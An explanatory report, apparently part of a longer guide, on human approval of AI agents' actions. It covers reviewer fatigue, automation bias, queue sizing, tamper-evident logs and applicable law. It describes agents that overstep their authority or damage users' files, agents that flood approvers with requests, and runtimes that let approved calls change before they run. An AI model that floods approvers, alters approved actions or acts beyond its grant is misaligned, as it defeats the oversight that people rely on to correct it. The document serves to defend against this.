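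Every order under the grant still goes through the release procedure. Step 5 reduces the remaining count and total in the same indivisible operation, so two orders can't both take the last use. ASU adds an overall limit that no grant can override. By default, five actions or $200 within ten minutes trigger a new approval request, excluding read-only actions. A purchasing company would need a higher amount, but an overall limit is useful because several grants could otherwise add up to a sum that nobody had considered.

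The director should be able to revoke the grant immediately, without anyone else's approval. Revoking it stops later orders but doesn't recall one that Harlow Pumps already has. The ordering service must check the grant's status before each order and hold the order if it gets no answer. The grant should also end if Harlow Pumps changes its bank account or if the director loses her authority, since her successor may not want to answer for orders they never considered.

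In the ASU tests described earlier, the agent tried to use permission to email one recipient to email another. Grants cut its unauthorised success rate from 0.20 to 0.00 with the attentive simulated approver but raised it from 0.30 to 0.70 with the careless one, though each figure comes from only 20 trials. Without grants, the altered email reached the approver as an ordinary card. The attentive approver overlooked the new recipient about as often as Kodathala and colleagues had assumed, and they had set the careless approver to agree without reading 30% of the time. Grants made no difference in a separate test on AgentDojo, because none of its ordinary tasks repeats a similar action.

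A grant lets an approver authorize many actions after reading one request, so the company should make that request harder to rush through. ASU offers the grant as an "allow similar" box on the ordinary approval card. A separate card headed "Up to 6 orders, $40,000 in total" would make the grant harder to approve by habit, though nobody has tested this.

If the plant already knows the dates and prices of all six orders, it may not need a grant. SUDP lets one signature cover an ordered list of exact operations, which the approver sees together, so the director could approve all six orders at once with every field fixed. Those approvals would have to stay valid for months, so checking policy, price and need at each release would matter more than it does for the pumps.

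## Keeping requests within what people can judge

Suppose the pump order is the finance director's fortieth request of the day. It reached her by the correct route, and the card shows the true supplier and total. She taps "Approve" and signs without reading the card. The enforcement point finds a valid signature from an entitled person on the right digest, so it releases the order. None of the safeguards described so far can detect this.

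Three separate problems can lead to that tap:

| Problem | What happens | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Approval fatigue | She has answered so many routine requests that she stops reading them | Send her fewer requests |
| Automation bias | She agrees because software recommended the order, even if it is her first request of the day | Hide the recommendation until she has formed her own view |
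| Flooding | A faulty or hijacked agent keeps submitting requests until she approves one | Limit how many requests the agent can make |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. The preprint *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias causes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss problems the software didn't flag. The director might approve a bad order because a model recommended it, or overlook a wrong bank account because the card showed no warning next to the account.

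### How many reviewers the requests need

Suppose the company expands to 40 agents, each making 30 tool calls an hour. If the governing system escalates 5% of those 1,200 calls and each review takes three minutes, the workload is

```
40 × 30 × 0.05 × 3 minutes = 180 minutes of review per hour
```

That occupies three reviewers completely. If the system escalates 2%, the work falls to 72 minutes per hour, or 1.2 reviewers.

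Three reviewers would not be enough at 5%, because requests don't arrive evenly. Several may come at once, and reviewers can't use an earlier quiet spell to answer requests that didn't exist yet. If they have plenty of spare time, they soon clear the backlog. If they have little, the next cluster arrives before they have finished the last one. A standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and review times that vary widely around three minutes, gives these waits for three reviewers:

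| Share of calls escalated | Requests per hour | Reviewers' time in use | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 24 | 40% | 14 seconds |
| 4% | 48 | 80% | 3 minutes |
| 4.5% | 54 | 90% | 8 minutes |
| 4.75% | 57 | 95% | 18 minutes |
| 5% | 60 | 100% | Grows without limit |

At 4.5%, the average wait is already longer than the five-minute default timeout in Microsoft's tutorial. A fourth reviewer would reduce the average wait at 5% to about a minute and a half.

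The calculation also assumes that any reviewer may answer any request. In the purchasing company, the manager can't approve a $45,000 order for the director, so each level of authority has its own queue. If the director can spare half an hour a day for approvals, she has time for ten careful reviews.

Overloaded reviewers can clear a queue by reading less, so a short queue doesn't prove that the company has enough reviewers. If the three reviewers spent one minute on each request instead of three, 60 requests an hour would occupy only one of them, and waits would be short.

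Careful review is expensive. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, an executive at the software company MongoDB cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent.

### What people do with approval prompts

The largest published figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests to run individual commands but reject 39% of the plans the assistant proposes. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

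Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was also promoting an automatic alternative to these prompts. Even so, the results make it hard to believe that people read every request.

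*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026, preprint) reports a smaller experiment in which people performed much better. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excess actions. Another group blocked 53.9% when a model handled the safest actions and asked them about only ten, including all seven excess ones.

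Removing eight routine prompts did not make people stricter, although 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue. A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. Their block rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group asked about every action. Sending a request to a person therefore doesn't ensure a careful answer.

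The information on the card also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a preprint, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but the file contains raw invoice data that the user had said not to share. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

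| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, and the researchers describe the study as exploratory. The overall pattern still suggests a trade-off, because reviewers with fuller displays approved fewer unsafe requests but spent about twice as long reading. A company that improves its cards should therefore expect longer reviews, and either reduce the number of requests or add reviewers.

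Studies of automation bias mostly concern work other than approving agent actions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, randomly assigned 2,784 people to different versions of a task in which they checked emissions figures that software had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply the right figure after flagging an error. An approval card that demands a written reason for refusal but allows approval with one tap may likewise lead approvers to accept requests they should refuse. Reasons are useful, so the card could offer a short list of common ones to tap.

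Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system.

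In a real-world trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who hadn't. This is evidence that the doctors didn't routinely copy the assessment, but the trial didn't test whether they would catch a wrong one.

The preprint *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned off prompts or approved everything automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Since every report involved damage, these counts don't measure how often review works.

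Much of the wider discussion is opinion. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the analyst Fern Halper says reviewers often just click "approve", and the adviser Dan Leiva says many lack the authority to object without being penalised, but neither offers measurements. Another preprint, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, not growing trust. The governing system should therefore never automatically turn a run of approvals into standing permission.

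### Why limits on requests only partly stop floods

An agent that can submit unlimited requests can keep submitting them until its approver makes a mistake. Kodathala and colleagues were able to check seven agent runtimes for a limit on pending requests, and none had one. In five of them, a single turn by the model left 20 requests pending. Microsoft's ADR 0030 leaves such limits to the company that installs the software.

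By default, ASU allows one waiting request per session, three per user across all sessions, and six calls a minute per session. It also merges identical retries and locks out a requester after three refusals.

In the tests, every flood eventually got an approval when these limits were off. With the limits on, 45% to 60% still succeeded, and the results were the same for every design that tied the approval to the exact action. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the uncertainty is large (39% to 78% for the default policy). The approver was simulated, again with assumed error rates, so these results don't predict how people would respond. Each flood stayed within one session, so the tests didn't cover the per-user limit.

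A simple calculation shows why the limits helped only partly. If an approver wrongly agrees to a bad request with probability q and the agent gets k independent chances, the chance of at least one approval is

```
1 − (1 − q)^k
```

With q at 20%, at least one of 20 requests is approved 99% of the time, and at least one of three is approved 49% of the time. Cutting q to 5% lowers the figure for three requests to 14%. Limits therefore work best with a card that makes bad requests easier to recognise. The third card should also tell the director that she has just refused two requests from the same agent. An operator should then find out what is wrong with the agent, since answering more of its requests won't fix the problem.

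### Remedies and their costs

The company can combine several measures, each of which has a cost:

| Measure | How the company might use it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on waiting requests | Each agent may have one order awaiting approval | An unimportant order can hold up an urgent one |
| Merging duplicates | Retries with the same digest join the first request | Loose matching could merge two genuine orders |
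| Lockout after refusals | Three refusals stop the agent's requests | Legitimate orders stop too |
| Higher thresholds | The agent may place larger orders alone | Nobody reviews those orders in advance |
| Batching | The manager reviews similar orders together | Orders wait for the batch, and one bad order is easier to miss |
| Rotation | Reviewers change over during the day | The company needs more people with enough authority |
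| Planted test requests | Approvers occasionally receive a fake bad order | The tests use up time and may annoy approvers |

Lockout needs the most care because it can block legitimate requests. Suppose a forged email leads the purchasing agent to submit three strange orders, and the director refuses them all. If the lockout covers the whole agent, the agent can't request the pumps that afternoon, even though the plant needs them. An outsider could also use forged emails to halt the company's purchasing. The lockout should therefore apply first to the task that produced the bad orders, and to the whole agent only if refusals continue across tasks. During a lockout, the plant supervisor should be able to submit the pump order under her own login, and a named operator should be able to lift the lockout after investigating.

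Raising thresholds reduces the workload most directly, but the governing system must never raise them automatically in response to a long queue. The people who control the authority table should decide, using the cost comparison described earlier. In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, each prompt made the approver more likely to agree to the next one. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time with no prompts, 35% with prompts for everything, and 31% with prompts only for amounts and new payees. Under that last policy, however, most of the successful attacks were actions it allowed without asking. The ranking changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the simulation can't show which policy is best for a real company.

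Batching saves time only on work that similar orders have in common. Suppose the approver spends one of the three minutes looking up the supplier, and ten orders go to the same supplier. Reviewing them together takes 21 minutes instead of 30, because the supplier is looked up only once. Each order should keep its own digest and "Refuse" button, and large or unusual orders, such as the pumps, should stay out of the batch.

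The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is a reason to move reviewers to other work before they have answered 50 requests. But Anthropic didn't test whether a break restores their attention, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest in other ways. A replacement reviewer also needs the authority to approve the orders and enough knowledge of them to object.

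### Whether a model should approve requests

Proponents of automated approvers argue that people already approve almost everything, so a model that screens routine actions saves their attention for difficult cases. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. In actual use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker because users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes and a model graded the harm.

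Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a less favourable result for an earlier version of the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far and needlessly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. At 1,200 calls an hour, it would needlessly block about five. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it took an instruction to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Its main weakness was therefore judging authority, which the purchasing company can check against its authority table without a model.

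Critics object that an automated approver removes the independent human decision that an approval is supposed to prove. ADR 0030 rules out automated approvers where a human must approve. Yan adds that automated review can be opaque and that the model makes choices the user never specified. A model's accuracy also depends on what it reads, as shown earlier by the large difference in accuracy between agents' descriptions and full cards.

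Both camps would still send some requests to a person. Anthropic describes its classifier as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". It returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. TechTarget also quotes Babak Hodjat of the IT company Cognizant, who wants to delegate more decisions as trust grows but has agents flag unusual transactions for people. For the purchasing company, the two views would lead to roughly this division:

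| Request | Who decides, according to proponents | Who decides, according to critics |
|---|---|---|
| Filters for $1,200, within the agent's limits | Nobody needs to | Nobody needs to |
| A seal kit for $6,500, which the plant buys every month | A model | The purchasing manager |
| Three pumps for $45,000 | The finance director | The finance director |
| An order from an agent that the model has blocked repeatedly | A person | A person |

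The main disagreement is over routine requests that exceed the agent's authority, like the one for the seal kit. The standing grant described earlier would resolve the seal kit case, because the director approves the purchases once and the software only checks that each order stays within her limits. A model could still hold any order that looks wrong.

If the model also recommends a decision on the pump order, the director should record her own view before she sees the recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. This takes extra time, so the company might reserve it for large orders.

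### Measuring whether review changes anything

A high approval rate does not show that reviewers are careless, and a lower one doesn't show that they are careful. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are bad. One reviewer refuses exactly those 30, and another refuses 30 at random without reading any:

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| All requests approved | 97% | 97% |
| Bad requests approved | 0% | 97% |
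| Good requests approved | 100% | 97% |

The overall approval rate is the same, but the random reviewer would stop only about one of the 30 bad requests. Anthropic's 97% figure could therefore reflect excellent or useless review, and only the experiment with dangerous commands indicates which is closer to the truth. Hossain and colleagues report the approval rates for unsafe and legitimate requests side by side, because a reviewer who refused everything would score perfectly on the unsafe ones.

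The company should also record:

- how often a refusal, question or correction changed an order, and whether later facts supported the change;
- how many approved orders later turned out to be wrong;
- how long approvers took, and whether they sped up or refused less as the day went on;
- how many requests expired before anyone answered;
- how often a wrong recommendation changed an approver's correct first judgement, a measure that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a preprint on pathology, describes.

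Real unsafe requests are so rare that measuring how often approvers accept them takes a long time. Jarmak gives the example of 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defective items, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

The company can get more cases by planting requests. It might send the director a fake pump order with a slightly altered bank account and record whether she refuses it. The fake should name a test system as the receiving service, so that the live ordering service would reject her signature if she approved it. The company should tell her in advance that it runs such tests and give her the result soon after each one.

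Even this test is slow. At one planted order a week, 20 results would take almost five months to collect, and if she caught 14 of them, her true detection rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Testing her more often would be faster but could make her unusually suspicious, so the result might not reflect her ordinary work. The company could pool results from several approvers to detect a general decline, though that could hide one person who approves everything.

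Some reviews will rarely change an order. The Business Times piece argues that a checkpoint may still be necessary for audit or accountability, provided the company can explain which risk the checkpoint controls. If the director approves every pump order for a year, the company may decide to raise the agent's limit. Until it does, the orders need her approval.

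## Testing the chain and keeping records that outsiders can check

Planted requests test whether the finance director reads what she approves. The company also has to test the software that handles orders before and after her approval, by sending orders through the whole chain and checking what reaches the supplier. Once the system is live, the company needs records that let an auditor, or a lawyer for Harlow Pumps, work out who approved an order without taking the company's word for it.

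### An acceptance test for the pump order

The company should run the test on a copy of its system connected to a test account at the supplier, Harlow Pumps. If Harlow doesn't offer one, a small program that accepts and lists orders will do. Each row below starts with a fresh $45,000 pump order and changes one thing.

| Condition | Expected result | Evidence, besides the supplier's list of orders |
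|---|---|---|
| The director approves and nothing changes | One order | Every field at the supplier matches the approved descriptor |
| The director refuses | No order | The log contains her signed refusal |
| The quantity changes from three to four after she approves | No order | The log gives a digest mismatch as the reason |
| The approval expires before release | No order | The log gives expiry as the reason |
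| The system presents the approval again after release | Still one order | The log shows that the approval was already spent |
| Two copies of the ordering program try to release the order together | One order | The log has one consumption entry |
| An operator restores the agent to a state saved before release | Still one order | The agent receives the stored result |
| The purchasing manager signs instead of the director | No order | The log says that $45,000 exceeds her limit |
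| Someone signs with a revoked or unknown key | No order | The log names the key check |
| Nobody on the route answers | No order | The log shows each notification and the closing of the request |
| The authority table or the revocation service is down | No order | The request is still waiting |
| The log is down | No order | The approval is still unspent |

The supplier's list is better evidence of whether an order was blocked than the governing system's status message. A "blocked" message shows only that one program printed it, and the order may still have gone out through a retry or a second tool.

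An empty list is weak evidence by itself, because a broken test connection also produces one. The company should run the unchanged order before and after each test that expects no order, and wait longer than the longest retry delay before counting the orders. It should also check the log for the reason each order failed. If the order for four pumps failed only because its approval had expired, the test hasn't shown that the digest comparison works.

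The company can find out whether the test detects a missing safeguard by switching off one check in the copy and running the table again. If it disables the entitlement check and the order signed by the purchasing manager still doesn't go out, something else is blocking that order. Kodathala and colleagues compared approval designs in a similar way, building each weaker design by removing particular properties from the same gateway.

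Most rows need only a few runs, but the one with two copies of the ordering program needs more because its result depends on timing. If the fault produced a second order in 1% of collisions, there would still be about a 5% chance that 300 independent runs would all miss it, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. Ruling out a rarer fault takes more runs, or a test program that forces the two copies to collide at the worst moment.

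The company should repeat the whole test after every software update. A published report had listed versions of the Agno runtime up to 3.0.9 as allowing a call to change after approval. Kodathala and colleagues ran one probe on 3.0.9, 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, and the call could still change in all three. A customer who upgraded past the listed range and skipped the test would have wrongly assumed the fault was gone.

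### When the approval cannot be recorded

The last row of the table reflects a fault in real software. *ADR-132* (2026), a later design record for TYPO3, the content management system mentioned above, reports that the software used to issue only a warning and carry on when it failed to store an approval. A destructive change could therefore run with no record of who had approved it. The software already stopped a run when it couldn't store the record of a completed write, but the developers had not applied that rule to approvals.

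The revised design adds two checks between the approval and the action. The decision must contain the digest of the calls that the reviewer saw, and a missing digest counts as a mismatch. If the software can't store the approval, it doesn't run any group of calls that includes a write, and it treats an unknown tool as one that writes. When either check blocks the calls, the software normally returns the request to the waiting state so the reviewer can look again and decide.

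TYPO3 makes two exceptions. Read-only calls continue when the log is down, because they change nothing. A refusal also takes effect without a log entry, because blocking the refusal would leave the unwanted write open for someone else to approve. However, nobody can later tell who refused. The purchasing company could avoid this by saving the director's signed refusal on her phone and adding it to the log afterwards.

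The same document describes a fault that testing only one screen would miss. The system's main approval page compared digests, but a second page for trying out tools did not, so someone using the second page could approve calls it had never displayed. The company should therefore run its acceptance test through every page, app and programming interface that accepts approvals.

The log must record the approval before the pump order is released, and the result afterward. Harlow Pumps can only answer after the order has gone, so if the log fails in between, the release will have no recorded result. The company should treat this failure like a crash at the same point and ask Harlow Pumps whether the order arrived.

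### What ten agent runtimes provide

Many companies will start from an agent runtime with a built-in pause for approval. The audit of ten runtimes by Kodathala and colleagues suggests how many rows of the acceptance test such a pause would pass without further work.

The researchers wrote a test program for each runtime and ran it in an isolated environment. They replaced the language model with a stand-in that had fixed behaviour, so the results didn't depend on a model's output. They ran nine of the runtimes this way and only read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw, because it needs a working model. They audited two mechanisms each in CrewAI and AutoGen and one in each of the others, twelve in all.

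To test whether an approval was tied to the call, they considered who might change the arguments afterwards. An approver who edits them is using a legitimate feature. A mechanism passed if it prevented changes both by anyone who could resume the paused run and by anyone who could write to the database that stored it. It was rated partial if it prevented only changes by the first group. To test whether an approval could be used only once, they repeated the approved call, repeated it after restoring an earlier state, and tried the approval on a different call.

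| Property | Mechanisms measured | Result | Safeguard for the buyer to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call that runs is the approved one | 8 | 3 passed, 1 partial, 4 failed | Keep the digest outside the run and compare it just before release |
| An approval works only once | 7 | 2 passed, 5 partial | Record consumption in a database that doesn't roll back with the agent |
| The number of waiting requests has a limit | 7 | None had one | Cap requests outside the runtime |
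| A third party can verify the approval record | None, by reading only | None produced such a record | Have the approver sign the digest |

In three of the four binding failures, the runtime took the arguments from saved state or from a message history supplied when it resumed, and nothing checked them against what the approver had seen. In the fourth, which the researchers rate as low severity, other code could still modify the arguments after approval. The partial result came from a runtime that rejected mismatched answers but trusted its own session database. Both mechanisms that passed the single-use test request a new approval for every call, which protects against reuse but adds to the approver's workload.

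The counts leave out 32 results that rest on the researchers' reading of code or documentation. One runtime, smolagents, had no approval mechanism to test. The team wrote manual test procedures for three widely used proprietary programming assistants, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, but did not run them, so the survey has no results for these tools. The survey also doesn't count whether an agent could reach its own approval step. In the researchers' threat model, any approval code that runs inside the agent's process fails that test by definition.

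The survey tested each runtime's documented mechanism, so its four failures out of eight don't estimate how many companies have this problem. Kodathala and colleagues note that a careful integrator can close several gaps by displaying the arguments properly, storing approvals with a nonce and letting only a trusted service resume a run. The purchasing company's separate ordering service would do much of this, since it compares digests and records consumption itself. A buyer should still assume these safeguards are missing until the acceptance test shows otherwise.

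### What the record must contain

A line such as "REQ-7731 approved by finance director" is enough for someone who trusts the company's database. An outsider needs the material behind it:

| What the record contains | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|
| The action descriptor and its digest | What the company was about to buy |
| The requesting agent and person | Who started the purchase, and that neither approved it |
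| The authority table's version and digest, with the result of each rule | Why the order needed the director |
| Each notification, timeout and change of approver | Whether the request kept to its route |
| The digest of the approval card | What the system prepared for her to read |
| Her decision, signature and public key, with the key's enrolment record | Which key decided, and who vouched that it was hers |
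| The nonce, receiving service, issue time and expiry time | Whether the approval was fresh and meant for this order |
| The consumption time and transaction number | When the company released the order |
| The supplier's reply | What happened at the other end |

Refused, expired and failed requests need records too, since an auditor who sees only approvals can't tell whether anyone ever said no.

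Schrock's draft on authorisation receipts adds an optional field for the reason an agent escalated. The agent picks one of six codes: irreversibility, magnitude, uncertainty, novelty, lack of authority, or a policy rule. It may add up to 280 characters of explanation. If a fixed rule forced the escalation, the record must also identify that rule, even when another code fits better. The pump order would have the code "magnitude" and a reference to the agent's $5,000 limit. Fixed codes let an auditor count, for example, how often agents escalated because of novelty.

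The approver's signature covers the explanation field, but that proves only that the explanation was part of what she signed. The draft treats the explanation as the agent's claim, so the governing system should also record its own reason, computed from the authority table.

The draft's method for checking the display has a similar limit. The approver's signature can include a digest of what the signing software displayed, and a verifier that requires this evidence rejects the approval if the evidence is missing, doesn't match the action or comes from an untrusted source. Passing this check links the displayed text to the action, but doesn't prove that the text appeared on a working screen or that the director understood it.

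Such detailed records may expose bank accounts and personal data to people who only need to check a signature. *Mandato* therefore stores digests in place of sensitive values, and the company can disclose the values later if a dispute requires them. An ordinary digest hides short values poorly. An auditor who knows that an order cost a whole number of dollars up to $100,000 can use a computer to hash all 100,000 possibilities almost instantly and see which one matches. Schrock allows salted digests, which add a random value before hashing, and the company keeps that random value secret until it needs to reveal the price.

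### How a hash chain shows an alteration

In a hash-chained log, each entry's digest also depends on the digest of the entry before it. A toy version can multiply the previous chain value by 7, add the new order's amount in thousands of dollars and keep the remainder after division by 997. With a starting value of zero, three orders give:

| Entry | Amount | Original chain value | Chain value if someone changes 45 to 54 |
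|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 54 |
| 2 | 30 | 345 | 408 |
| 3 | 140 | 561 | 5 |

An auditor who wrote down 561 last month will notice the change to the first entry, even though the other two amounts are the same. Real systems use a collision-resistant hash function and include the whole record:

```
chain value = H(previous chain value, this record)
```

The chain protects the log only if someone has a copy of a later chain value that the person altering the log can't change. Otherwise, an administrator who controls the whole log could edit the first entry and recompute everything after it. ASU makes this harder by computing the chain with a secret key, so an intruder without the key can't rebuild it. But the company has the key and could still rebuild the chain, which may be what an outsider is worried about.

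External time-stamping addresses that worry. The company sends its latest digest to an independent service, which adds the time, signs the digest and time together, and returns the result. The service receives only the digest, so the information about the pumps stays private. *Mandato* does this for batches of records. It combines the records' digests in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs until one digest remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove that the pump approval was in a batch of 1,024 records, the company needs to show the auditor only that record and ten digests, and can keep the other 1,023 records private.

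Schrock's draft adds another link by including the digest of the log's most recent receipt in what each approver signs. If someone later altered the pump receipt, the next approver's signature would refer to a receipt that no longer existed, and the company couldn't repair the link without asking her to sign again. This works only if approvers keep their own keys.

### Why omissions are harder to detect

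Suppose the time-stamping service signs the log's latest digest at 10:00 and again at 11:00, and the log records the pump approval at 10:10. If an administrator removes the entry at 11:20, the log no longer matches the 11:00 time-stamp. If the administrator removes it at 10:40 instead, the 11:00 time-stamp covers the shortened log, so the log appears consistent. If the system had never written the entry, there would have been nothing to chain.

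*Mandato* acknowledges this gap and suggests more frequent time-stamps or a second party that also signs the log. More frequent time-stamps leave less time for a deletion but can't reveal a call that was never logged. The preprint's statement that an auditor could verify completeness without trusting the operator is therefore too strong. Its argument for completeness is that every call has to pass through its proxy, which an auditor can't confirm from the log alone.

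The remedy is to compare the log with records that someone else keeps. If suppliers list 212 orders for September and the company's log has 211 releases, one order went out without a record. *Mandato* describes a planned test of this kind. The team will restart components and interrupt services, then check that the log has an entry for every call that reached the receiving server. The target is 100%, and any missing entry counts as a defect. The team has not reported results.

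Refusals are harder to recover because a refused order never reaches the supplier. The director's phone could keep a signed copy of each decision, which an auditor could compare with the log. Consecutive request numbers also help, because if the log jumps from REQ-7730 to REQ-7732, somebody has to explain what happened to the pump order. Neither method finds a request that the system dropped before numbering it or telling anyone.

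According to Schrock's draft, a receipt that passes offline verification also doesn't prove that the order was carried out or was lawful. An auditor who wants to know whether the company bought the pumps has to check Harlow Pumps' records or inspect the pumps.

### Which legal texts bind whom

The laws and guidance that vendors cite for approval systems differ in force, and some don't apply to a company that buys pumps:

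| Text | Status | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | Binding law, with the duties postponed | Providers of high-risk AI systems, with related duties for the organisations that use them |
| eIDAS, Article 26 | Binding conditions for one class of signature | Anyone who wants a signature to count as "advanced" under EU law |
| MAS Guidelines on AI Risk Management | Supervisory expectations | Financial institutions in Singapore |
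| SAFR | Proposed industry framework | Nobody |
| Mandato's table of legal duties | A designer's own claim | Nobody |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard or override their output or stop them. It also explicitly mentions automation bias. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, but for remote biometric identification, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, which resembles a two-person quorum.

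Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Ordering pumps isn't on the list, so Articles 12 and 14 would probably not cover the company's purchasing agent even then. They would apply if the company used an agent to screen job applicants.

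eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services, sets four conditions for an advanced electronic signature. The signature must be uniquely linked to the signatory, identify her, and make any later change to the signed data detectable. It must also be made with a signing key that she can use under her sole control "with a high level of confidence".

A governing system that can sign in the director's name without her fails the last condition, sole control. A passkey on her phone meets it much better, provided that nobody else can unlock the phone. The signature must still meet the other three conditions, and identifying her depends on the company's enrolment records. The regulation also allows remote signing services to hold keys for their customers, so she can have sole control of a key she doesn't hold herself, as long as the service can't use it without her.

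The law doesn't require the company to use advanced signatures for internal approvals, and a court cannot reject a signature as evidence merely because it is electronic. A qualified signature, which must meet further conditions on the device and the certificate, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Courts also presume that a qualified time-stamp gives the right time and that the data it covers is unaltered. With an ordinary time-stamp, the company would have to prove both.

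The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on AI Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They cover every financial institution and every form of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

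The second phase matters most for approval systems. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, it covers testing, monitoring and human control, and starts on 8 October 2028. The first phase includes an inventory that names the people accountable for each AI system. A bank stays accountable for AI it buys, so it can't leave the acceptance test to the vendor of its approval software.

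MAS may consider an institution's compliance with its guidelines when it assesses that institution's risk, so a bank has a strong reason to follow them even though they are not law and breaching them is not an offence. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance AI agents need.

SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime) looks more specific to agents but has less official weight. It proposes a checkpoint between each agent's decision and its execution, and covers what the agent may do, how the system assesses a proposed action and which records the institution keeps. Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* describes it as a framework developed by industry under an MAS initiative. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) reports that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor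 a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't predict what future guidance or expectations will contain, although an opinion piece in The Business Times calls it "more granular guidance". *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS has also released open-source software that implements SAFR for firms to experiment with. Running that software would not show that a bank meets the Guidelines.

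*Mandato* matches its features to Articles 12 and 14, eIDAS and other EU laws in a table labelled "indicative, not legal advice". It argues that what matters under Article 12 is being able to show that logs are complete and unaltered. That would make the logs better evidence, but Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or external time-stamps. For Article 14, it relies on a screen that shows the approver the proposed call beside the clause that triggered escalation. The team has not yet measured whether people can oversee the agent effectively with that screen, but it plans to measure how long approvers take and how often they abandon a request.

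The legal benefit that *Mandato* expects from eIDAS also depends on a later version, because the basic design uses ordinary time-stamps and the qualified ones come with the target configuration. A buyer told that such a product "complies with eIDAS" should ask which kind of time-stamp the installed version uses and who can operate the signing keys.
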